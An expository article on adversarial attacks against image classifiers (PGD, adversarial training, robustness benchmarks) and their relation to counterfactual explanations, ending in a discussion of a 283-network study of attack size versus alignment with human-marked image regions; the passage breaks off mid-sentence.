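# Adversarial Perturbations as Counterfactual Explanations, and the Trade-off Between Attack Strength and Relevance to Human Perception

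## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and counterfactual explanations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning model answer wrongly while people still judge the input as they did before. The altered input is an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is an adversarial attack. A counterfactual explanation is also a small change to an input that would have changed a model's decision, but it is presented as the reason for that decision. Nearly all the evidence on how the two relate comes from image classifiers. If a network stops answering "snow monkey" because an attack distorted the animal's face, a person can see why. If faint speckle over the background has the same effect, it reveals a flaw in the network. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared 283 image networks and reported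 a trade-off in which the networks that took a large change to fool were mostly those whose successful attacks missed the parts of the image people rely on.

### Classifiers and input gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and the output is 1,000 scores. CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset common in work on attacks, has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each.

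A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x with correct label y. The loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the input gradient, written ∇ₓL, a list of 150,528 slopes, one for every number in the image.

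The input gradient helps explain why tiny changes to an image can matter. It gives the slope gᵢ of the loss with respect to each pixel value. If each value changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. If every value instead moves by the same tiny amount ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. That sum has 150,528 terms, none of them negative, so the total can be enough to change the predicted class even though no pixel has changed much.

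### Norms and budgets

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the overall size of the change regardless of how the attack distributes it across values.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets an attack change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255.

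Budgets in ℓ2 are harder to picture. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack that spreads an ℓ2 budget of 30 evenly over a 224 × 224 × 3 image changes each value by about 0.077 (30 divided by the square root of 150,528), or roughly 20 levels out of 255. An attack could also use the whole budget on one spot, since turning 300 black pixels white (a square of about 17 by 17) has an ℓ2 size of exactly 30. Shifting every value in that image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of only about 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead, every ℓ2 size is 255 times larger, so an ℓ2 figure means little without the pixel scale and the image size.

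### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their account of robustness. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and Π stands for the projection that keeps the image within the budget. In practice the attack runs as follows.

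1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget every value moves by α, up or down. With an ℓ2 budget the attack keeps the gradient's proportions, so values with steeper slopes move further.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value that has moved too far, and for ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole change until its length equals ε. Clip anything outside the valid pixel range as well.
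5. Repeat from step 2, and check whether the network's answer has changed.

Repeated steps help because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single large step and often does worse.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that PGD comes near the best that any gradient-based attack can do. The perturbations differed a good deal, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. Each run therefore returns one of many perturbations that raise the loss about equally, which matters if that perturbation is read as an explanation.

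Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a label the attacker has picked, for example to turn "monkey" into "dog". The smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted one, because it can lead to the nearest wrong class. Linsley and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, but explaining why a network answered "monkey" rather than "dog" requires a targeted change.

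### The smallest successful change

With a fixed budget, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Linsley and colleagues instead used binary search to find the smallest change that flips the network's answer on a given image. The search starts with one budget that is surely too small and one that is surely large enough, and runs the attack at a budget halfway between them. If the answer flips, that budget becomes the new upper end of the range, and if not, the new lower end. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds narrow it about a thousandfold. Linsley and colleagues did this for 1,000 ImageNet images per network, using three PGD steps, and defined a network's perturbation tolerance as the average ℓ2 distance between the clean and the attacked images.

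A search like this can only overestimate the size of the smallest successful change. If an attack flips the answer with a change of size 3, the smallest successful change has size 3 or less, and it could well be 1 if the search missed it. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no successful change exists at that budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst case. Linsley and colleagues accepted a short search of three steps because they had hundreds of networks to test. The estimate could also be looser for some networks than for others. If a network's gradients happen to point PGD in poor directions, its estimated tolerance will be too high.

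Robust accuracy has the same weakness, and the size of the error is easier to see there. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some using the network's gradients and some only its outputs. One entry, MeanSparse, classified 75.28% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to its unusual design. For another defence, extra restarts of the attacks lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four robust ImageNet networks that all score between 1.6 and 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. An attack that is better on average can still miss cases that another attack finds. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*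 (2026), a new attack that alters only a few pixels broke 455 CIFAR-10 test cases that an established attack missed, but it missed 263 that the established one broke.

Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The provable bound came with low accuracy on unaltered images, only 44.73%.

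### Two meanings of "attack strength"

Security researchers call an attack strong when it does a lot of damage with a small change. Mądry and colleagues describe a strong adversarial example as one that fools the network with high confidence using only a small perturbation, and in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* the stronger attack is the one that leaves lower robust accuracy at a given budget. Linsley and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense. They call a perturbation strong when it is large, and a network robust when only strong perturbations can fool it. From here on, attack strength means the size of the change that a successful attack needs, so a network with high perturbation tolerance is one that only strong attacks can fool.

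### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

S is the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most on a given image. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the average loss on the attacked images low. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each against the current weights, and then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. The attack has to run again at every training step because the weights have changed, and each PGD step needs its own gradient computation,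 so training takes several times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network has to be considerably larger to withstand attacks than to classify clean images.

If training made the loss small for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice, PGD finds only a good approximation to the inner maximum, and the outer minimisation never brings the loss close to zero on realistic images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues got 46% robust accuracy against their own PGD attack, and RobustBench reports 44.04% for the network it lists under their paper.

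Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. As of April 2, 2026, the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. An undefended network on the list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The leading network dates from 2024 and used 300 million synthetic images in training, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues describe the problem as still unsolved in the paper behind that entry, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

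Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unperturbed inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple artificial setting, and attributed this to robust networks learning different features from ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the loss of accuracy in 186 robust models from RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

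| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The gap for CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, is probably overestimated. In about half of all cases, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact architecture and used a related network instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to about 14 points. However, many leading robust models were trained on extra data, which by itself should raise accuracy, so the gap may leave out some of the accuracy lost to robustness.

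### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations came into machine learning from a legal debate about what people can expect to be told when software makes decisions about them. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. Instead of trying to describe the inner workings of its model, which may have millions of parameters, the bank could tell the applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She can use this explanation without knowing anything about the model. Wachter and colleagues suggest it could help her understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again.

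A counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, a phrase borrowed from philosophy. Such an explanation describes the model and need not be true of the world. In their example, someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. It is then correct that he would not have trusted a person with another star sign, even though the reason is foolish.

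A decision usually has several counterfactuals. For example, the loan might also have been approved with a smaller rise in income and a change of career. Wachter and colleagues think a varied set of counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one, since the nearest may involve something the applicant cannot change.

For an image classifier, the variables are pixel values, and finding the closest image that the classifier labels differently is mathematically the same problem an attacker solves. Choosing how to measure "closest" is difficult because a single pixel value, unlike the applicant's income, means nothing to a person by itself. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance to be made case by case. Work on images usually uses ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and the smallest change under either may be one that a person couldn't describe.

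## When a change that flips the prediction is an attack and when it is an explanation

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search problem that explainers and attackers share as

$$\underset{x' \in X}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{des})$$

where x is the original input, x′ the changed input, f the model and y_des the answer that the searcher wants. The distance d measures how far x′ has moved from x. The distance d′ measures how far the model's answer to x′ still is from the desired one, and λ sets the price of missing it. If λ is close to zero, the cheapest solution is to leave the input alone. If λ is very large, the search reaches the desired answer even at the cost of a large change. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until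 they find a close enough solution.

PGD approaches the same problem in reverse, limiting the size of the change in advance. Neither version has a term for the correct label of x′ or for what a person would see in it. Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about what else separates an attack from an explanation.

### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap when they proposed counterfactual explanations. They looked at DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They nevertheless doubted that the attacks of the time made good explanations. Attack researchers mostly used distances that favour tiny changes to a great many pixels, while a person can only take in a change to a few variables. Their own suggested distance is

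$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of variable k from its median in the data. Adding up absolute differences tends to leave most variables exactly as they were. Dividing by MAD_k makes a change cheap in a variable that varies widely anyway.

The choice of distance can determine whether a counterfactual makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black. One white student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the nearest counterfactual gave this student a race of −1.0.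 When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised the grade-point average to 8.4, far above any real one. After they divided each squared change by the variable's spread, the same search gave a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, which a student could have.

Wachter and colleagues also doubted the realism of adversarial images, which seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They argued that describing a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as staying close to the original. They concluded that counterfactuals could not reliably explain decisions about natural images until researchers could characterise those images better.

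### The meaning of the changed values

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two problems are formally the same, and reject both of these reasons for treating the results differently. They answer the point about distance with the one-pixel attacks of Su and colleagues, who found that changing a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to push a network into at least one wrong class. A one-pixel change is as sparse as a change can be, and a person can see it, but it still explains nothing. They answer the point about possible worlds with attacks that still work after someone prints the image and photographs it with a poor camera. These images can exist in the physical world, so it is hard to call them impossible.

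Some researchers think the difference between an attack and an explanation lies in what the changed numbers mean to people. Income means something to an applicant, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to someone looking at an image. The features a person would use to describe a building, such as its windows, are scattered over thousands of pixels in no fixed arrangement, so neither a sparse change nor a spread-out one will isolate them.

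Browne and Swift require an explanation to suit what its listener can be expected to understand, a requirement they take from Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other. They don't require the reason it gives to be a good one. A counterfactual that names race or gender explains a hiring decision, even if it only gives grounds for throwing the decision out.

### Wrong answers and closest changes

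Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples need not be the same thing just because they share a formula. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that is always correct. A search for the image nearest to a given 3 that the classifier labels differently might return a 9 that looks a lot like that 3. The 9 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. Unlike a counterfactual, an adversarial example therefore requires the model to make a mistake.

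His definitions build this in. They take a model f, an input x and a distance d.

- An alternative to x is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- A counterfactual to x is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial to x is an alternative at a distance below some limit ε whose answer is also wrong, so that f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

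Attacks and explanations also differ in how small the change must be. An attacker needs a change small enough for the purpose, and may prefer one slightly larger than necessary, since adversarials further from the decision boundary tend to work on other models too. An explanation needs the smallest change, because anything extra looks like a cause. Suppose a woman would have got a loan with a higher salary, and the bank shows her a successful applicant who has that salary but is also a man. She would reasonably conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the model ignores gender.

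Freiesleben also explains why the same formula yields sensible explanations for loan applications and errors for photographs. The photographs a network trained on occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes lie far apart in that space. The nearest input with a different answer is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's answers on such inputs are unreliable. Loan data has fewer variables and simpler links between them, and models of it often extrapolate better.

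This account differs from Browne and Swift's on cases where the variables have meaning but the change is still a trick. In Freiesleben's loan example, a model has learned from past records that people with more pets tend to repay, and an applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful variable, but the change deceives the model. He also notes that Ballet and colleagues built attacks on tabular data by asking experts which features were irrelevant to a decision and changing mainly those. He concludes that whether the variables have meaning cannot be what separates explanations from attacks.

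He is right about that, but it doesn't refute Browne and Swift's main point. The two extra pets explain why the application succeeded, and anyone auditing the bank's model would want to know about them. Freiesleben's definition depends on whether the model is wrong about the changed input, while Browne and Swift's test depends on whether a person can learn anything from the change, so the same change can be both an attack and an explanation, or neither.

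### Four hard cases

Applying both tests to images shows where they part.

| Change to the image | Model's answer | People's answer | Attack, judged by the true label? | Explanation, judged by meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible noise | changes | stays | yes | no |
| Visible change to the object itself | changes | changes in the same way | no | yes |
| Visible change that the model ignores | stays | changes | no, since the model's answer has not changed | no changed answer to explain |
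| Strong noise in the background | changes | stays | yes, if the limit ε is large enough | only in part |

Invisible noise that changes a prediction from "snow monkey" to "dog" is an adversarial, since the picture still shows a monkey. It is also a counterfactual if no smaller change would flip the prediction. Under Freiesleben's definitions, it fails to be a counterfactual explanation only because a person must be able to understand the presentation. He suggests presenting image counterfactuals by simply showing them, but with invisible noise the person would see two pictures that look identical. His definition thus reintroduces Browne and Swift's demand for meaning.

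Most readers would expect an explanation to show a change that flips both the model's answer and a person's. In Freiesleben's example, a line at the lower left separates a 6 from a 5 for both the classifier and a human reader. The classifier's new answer is correct, so the changed image is not an attack. Under a strict definition, it is rarely a counterfactual either, because only the smallest change that flips the answer counts, and for an ordinary network some invisible noise nearly always flips it with a much smaller change than a pen stroke. The image with the stroke is then only an alternative, and showing it next to the original gives what Freiesleben calls a contrastive explanation.

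A better distance would count a faint speckle as a large change and a missing line as a small one. Freiesleben regards it as an open empirical question whether such a distance would solve the problem, but he gives reasons for doubt. An adversarial image can look almost identical to the original, so any distance that matches human judgement should also treat the two as close, and the search will still find the noise. Distances based on a network's internal features have a different problem, since some of these features respond to several unrelated things. Following Ilyas and colleagues, he attributes the difficulty partly to the model, which has not learned the robust concepts that people use. If so, the better remedy is a network in which small noise doesn't flip the prediction.

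The third case is the reverse of the usual attack: the image changes enough for people to give a new answer, but the model's answer stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) contrasts these failures of invariance with the familiar failures of sensitivity. Reducing one kind can increase the other. Suppose that erasing 12 white pixels from a handwritten 6 turns it into a 5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 size of that change is the square root of 12, or about 3.5. A network that keeps the answer "6" under every change up to size 4 resists all noise up to that size, but it must also call this 5 a 6.

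Freiesleben's definitions cover only changes that flip the model's prediction, so they exclude invariance attacks, which leave the prediction unchanged even though it is now wrong. The usual notion of an adversarial example also excludes them, because it requires that people judge the image as they did before. Invariance attacks are still informative, because they identify something that matters to people and that the network ignored. They also limit how much tolerance is desirable, since a network that only a very large change can fool may be ignoring changes it should notice.

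Large, visible noise in the background is the hardest case to classify as an attack or an explanation. People can see the noise and still see a monkey, so the model's new answer is wrong. Freiesleben's definition does not require the change to be invisible, so whether the image counts as adversarial depends on ε, which the attacker chooses. As an explanation, the pattern of the noise is as uninformative as the single pixel in a one-pixel attack, but its location shows that changing the background alone was enough to change the answer. A person can understand this, and it may be reason to distrust the network. It is weaker than the claim that the network recognised the monkey by its background, because it shows that the background can override the animal but not how much the background contributed to the original answer.

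### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model uses, and plausible if it makes sense to people. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible when the model relies on something people do not see. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by a faint texture that happened to accompany each animal in its training photographs. Noise that flips "cat" to "dog" might consist of little more than the dog texture. It would then correctly show what the network uses, but look meaningless to a person.

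Suppose someone uses an image generator, trained on the same photographs, to turn the cat into a convincing dog. The network again predicts "dog" because of the texture, which the generator has reproduced along with a longer muzzle and floppy ears. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the muzzle and ears caused the prediction. The loan applicant who sees a successful man with a higher salary makes the same mistake. The picture has changed more than was necessary to flip the prediction, and people attribute the decision to the changes they can see. Catching the error would require a further test that changes the muzzle but not the texture. Methods for generating counterfactual images have to address this risk.

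Substitute models carry a similar danger. An attacker without access to a model can train a substitute, find changes that fool it, and try them on the original. The attack succeeds if the changes fool the original too. Freiesleben warns against producing explanations this way, because a counterfactual for the substitute may describe reasons that do not apply to the original.

Noise also has limits as a faithful explanation. It shows that the model's answer would have been different if the pixels had changed in just this way, but not that nothing else mattered. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The same caution applies to the many perturbations that PGD can find for one image. Each is sufficient to change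 the model's answer, but none is the reason for the original answer.

The best reply from those who require understandable explanations is that faithfulness is too easy to achieve. A printout of all the network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody would call it an explanation. Browne and Swift write that "there can be no explanation without semantics", and on their view the adversarial noise is a true fact about the network that still needs explaining. They want the meaning to come from the network itself, so they are not favouring an appealing explanation over a true one. In an example they imagine, the network labelled an image "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. With an activation of 0.87, the label would have been "car". If the neuron did track hubcaps, this explanation would be both faithful and understandable.

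Browne and Swift report that neurons with a clear meaning seem to be the exception, and they mention one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. They acknowledge that, on their view, no explanation is available where a network's features match nothing that people have words for. This seems right for a loan applicant or a patient. But for an engineer, invisible noise that flips an answer is useful evidence of a fault even if she can't say what the noise depicts, and a plausible picture that hid the fault would do harm. The conflict is therefore sharpest for ordinary image networks. It would shrink for any network where the smallest changes that flip the prediction were also changes that people could recognise.

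### Tables and graphs

With images, one can at least ask people whether the picture still shows a monkey. Data in tables, with one row for each person and one column for each variable, offers no such check. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared methods from the two fields on data of this kind. They assumed that the model is linear near the input in question, so that its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weight of each variable. The smallest change, by ℓ2 size, that brings the score to a target s is then

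$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

Suppose a bank's model adds 0.6 points for each thousand pounds of income and 0.8 for each pet, subtracts a constant, and approves anyone who reaches zero. An applicant has a score of −5. The squared weights add up to 1, so the smallest change that gets the applicant approved is 5 times the weights, or £3,000 more income and four more pets. The DeepFool attack takes exactly this step. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that, with particular settings, the explanation method of Wachter and colleagues and the attack of Carlini and Wagner give the same result. For other settings, they derived limits on how far apart the results can be, which tighten as the applicant's score gets closer to the target. Their proofs hold only where a linear approximation of the model is good, and a neural network may be far from linear between the original input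 and the changed one.

Requiring realistic results does not separate attacks from explanations either. Some methods of each kind search only among rows that a generative model could have produced, which should satisfy Wachter and colleagues' wish for counterfactuals that describe possible worlds. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that one such explanation method and one such attack solve the same problem when they use the same generator and the explanation method may change every variable. In experiments on data from areas such as lending and criminal justice, the results of these two methods were more alike than those of the other methods compared.

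Whether the four pets are an attack therefore depends on the true label, in this case whether the applicant would repay, which the applicant's data doesn't show. Freiesleben admits that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using causal knowledge instead. A change would count as adversarial if it flips the prediction by altering features that have no causal effect on the outcome. Under that rule, the change in pets is adversarial and the change in income is not. The rule requires at least a partial causal model, and Freiesleben concedes that such models are very hard to obtain and may not suit pixels at all.

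Graphs add another complication because the input includes links between nodes. A graph neural network might classify a loan applicant from her own data and that of the people she is linked to. Attacks on such networks mostly add links, while methods for explaining them mostly delete links. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two and illustrates why with an applicant called Alice. Approval requires an income above 5 and more than 3 links. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly 3 links, so deleting links can never get her approved. An attack could get her approved by linking her to a billionaire, but she couldn't use that as advice. A link to an ordinary peer would also get her approved, and she could plausibly make one.

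Their method takes candidate links to add from an existing attack, and candidates to delete from Alice's neighbourhood. It then minimises a weighted sum of three terms: whether the prediction flips, how many links change and how unnatural the new graph looks. The last term rises if a node gains or loses many links for its size, or if the share of its neighbours that are linked to each other shifts. On Cora, a network of scientific papers joined by citations, the method flipped the prediction for 70% of the nodes it tried when additions and deletions were penalised equally. When Zhang and colleagues penalised additions so heavily that only deletions fitted within the limit, the share fell to 42%.

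One comparison ranked ten methods on six datasets, with 1 as the best rank. Nettack, an attack, had an average rank of 3.3 for flipping predictions and 8.0 for plausibility. CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes links, averaged 4.7 and 2.3. ATEX-CF averaged 1.2 on both, but part of its lead comes from the choice of measure, because the plausibility score uses the same two quantities that the method minimises. The score also ignores the subject matter, so a link by which an old paper cites a newer one could easily pass as plausible. The "misclassification rate" in these comparisons is the share of nodes whose prediction differs from the model's original prediction, whether or not the original was correct. It therefore counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike, although by Freiesleben's definition only the new mistakes could be attacks.

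## The trade-off between the size of an attack and its relevance to people

The smallest change that flips an image classifier's answer can be large or small, and it may alter an animal's face or the snow behind the animal. A trade-off between the change's size and its relevance to people is a finding about real networks only if the two can vary separately. They can in linear classifiers, for which the smallest change is easy to calculate.

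### Size and location in three linear classifiers

Suppose an image has 101 pixels. People need one of them, the diagnostic pixel, to recognise the object, and the other 100 are background. A linear classifier, like the bank's model with its weights for income and pets, gives the image a score of 2 and answers "monkey" for any score above zero. The smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero alters each pixel in proportion to its weight. The size of this change is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 2/‖w‖₂. Three classifiers that all give the image a score of 2 need very different changes.

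| Classifier | Weight on the diagnostic pixel | Weight on each background pixel | Smallest ℓ2 change | Share of its squared length on the diagnostic pixel | Smallest ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1 | 0.1 | 1.41 | half | 0.18 |
| Object-only | 1 | 0 | 2 | all | 2 |
| Background-only | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | none | 0.4 |

The smallest ℓ2 change for the mixed classifier lowers the diagnostic pixel by 1 and every background pixel by 0.1. The squared changes add up to 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, and half of that comes from the diagnostic pixel. The object-only classifier needs a larger change, all of it on the pixel people use. The background-only classifier needs the largest change, 0.4 on every background pixel, which leaves the object unchanged.

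The object-only classifier does better than the mixed one on both counts, so the geometry does not force a trade-off. The size of the change depends on the score relative to the norm of the weight vector, and its location depends on which weights are large. In a neural network, the input gradient plays the role of the weights, at least near the given image. A network that relies weakly on many background pixels can therefore be hard to fool without being any better at recognizing the object. Linsley and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, a network with very high perturbation tolerance whose successful attacks alter a single unnoticeable pixel at the edge of the image.

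The robustness ranking of the three classifiers also depends on the norm. For ℓ∞, the smallest change that flips the decision is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. By that measure, the object-only classifier is the hardest to fool, and a change one fifth as large fools the background-only classifier. Having many small weights protects a classifier far better against an ℓ2 attack than against an ℓ∞ attack, which can change every pixel by the maximum amount at once.

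### The ClickMe maps

Real photographs have no single diagnostic pixel, so a comparison with people needs a record of which regions they use. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected one with an online game called ClickMe. A player saw a labelled ImageNet photograph and used the mouse to paint the parts most informative for recognising the object. After the first click, a bubble of 14 by 14 pixels appeared wherever the cursor went. Meanwhile, an image network classified a version of the photograph that showed only the painted parts, each enlarged to 21 by 21 pixels. The round ended when the network recognised the object or after 7 seconds, and 47% of rounds reached the time limit. Players earned points for the time left, and the highest scorers won prizes.

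The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images, about 2.4 per image. The final map for each image scores each location by how often players painted it. For animals, the maps nearly always centre on the face, even for snakes. For vehicles and other objects, they concentrate on the front and on distinctive parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

Since scoring depended on a network's guesses, players might have learned to mark what helped the network instead of what they used themselves. The researchers had earlier run a two-player version in which a second person did the guessing, and the maps from the two games correlated strongly.

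In another test of the maps, 120 new people saw briefly flashed photographs and had 550 milliseconds to judge whether each one contained an animal. One group saw photographs masked to reveal only the regions ranked highest by ClickMe. The other saw only the regions ranked highest by Salicon, a dataset that records where people's attention goes when they look at a picture without a task. The ClickMe group reached its best performance with 40% of the marked features visible, which was 6% of the pixels. The Salicon group did not reach its best performance until the whole image was visible.

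This is good evidence that the marked regions are enough for people to detect an animal. It is weaker evidence about ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include many breeds of dog. The features that show an animal is a dog may not distinguish one terrier breed from another, and an untargeted attack on a dog photograph may well change the model's prediction to a similar breed.

### Accuracy, tolerance and alignment in 283 networks

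Linsley and colleagues took 265 ready-made networks from TIMM, a public library of image models. Of these, 127 were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and 123 were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information among all the patches. The other 15 combined the two designs. The researchers trained another 18 themselves, four with adversarial training and 14 with the neural harmonizer, a method that pushes a network to use the regions people mark.

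To search for the smallest successful change, they drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category and each with a ClickMe map. They chose ℓ2 attacks partly so that they could compare the changes with the maps. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, so there are almost no differences in size to compare with human judgements of importance.

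A network's adversarial alignment is the Spearman correlation between the attack and the ClickMe map, averaged over the 1,000 photographs. A Spearman correlation is the correlation between two rankings, here of locations by how much the attack changed them and by how important they are to people. A value of 1 means the rankings agree, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. Only the order matters, so if a map marked just the diagnostic pixel in the 101-pixel image, the mixed classifier and the object-only classifier would both score 1, although half of the mixed classifier's change lies on the background. The background-only classifier would score −1.

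More accurate networks tended to take larger changes to fool, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and perturbation tolerance. Attacks on them also tended to fall further from the regions people marked, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. EVA-giant, a large transformer and the most accurate network tested at 89.57%, had an alignment of −0.15. MixNet-L, a small convolutional network with an accuracy of 78.98%, had an alignment of 0.38. EVA-giant was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained networks and roughly 22 percentage points more accurate.

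An attack spread evenly over the image would have an alignment of about zero, so EVA-giant's score of −0.15 means that the attacks changed the marked regions somewhat less than the rest. Linsley and colleagues found that successful attacks on six transformers with accuracies above 86% could be visible and still leave the object mostly untouched. They describe the attack on EVA-giant as falling mainly on the background.

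Transformers were also more tolerant on average, while convolutional networks were better aligned. On a plot of tolerance against alignment, most networks lay along a Pareto front, a boundary where no network is better than another on one measure without being worse on the other. Networks were either tolerant, with misaligned attacks, or easy to fool, with moderately aligned attacks. The adversarially trained networks were a partial exception because they combined high tolerance with moderate alignment, but they were also inaccurate.

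The evidence for the trade-off itself is this plot, because the paper gives no correlation between tolerance and alignment. The two correlations with accuracy do not determine it. If accuracy has correlation a with one quantity and b with another, the correlation r between those two quantities can lie anywhere in the range

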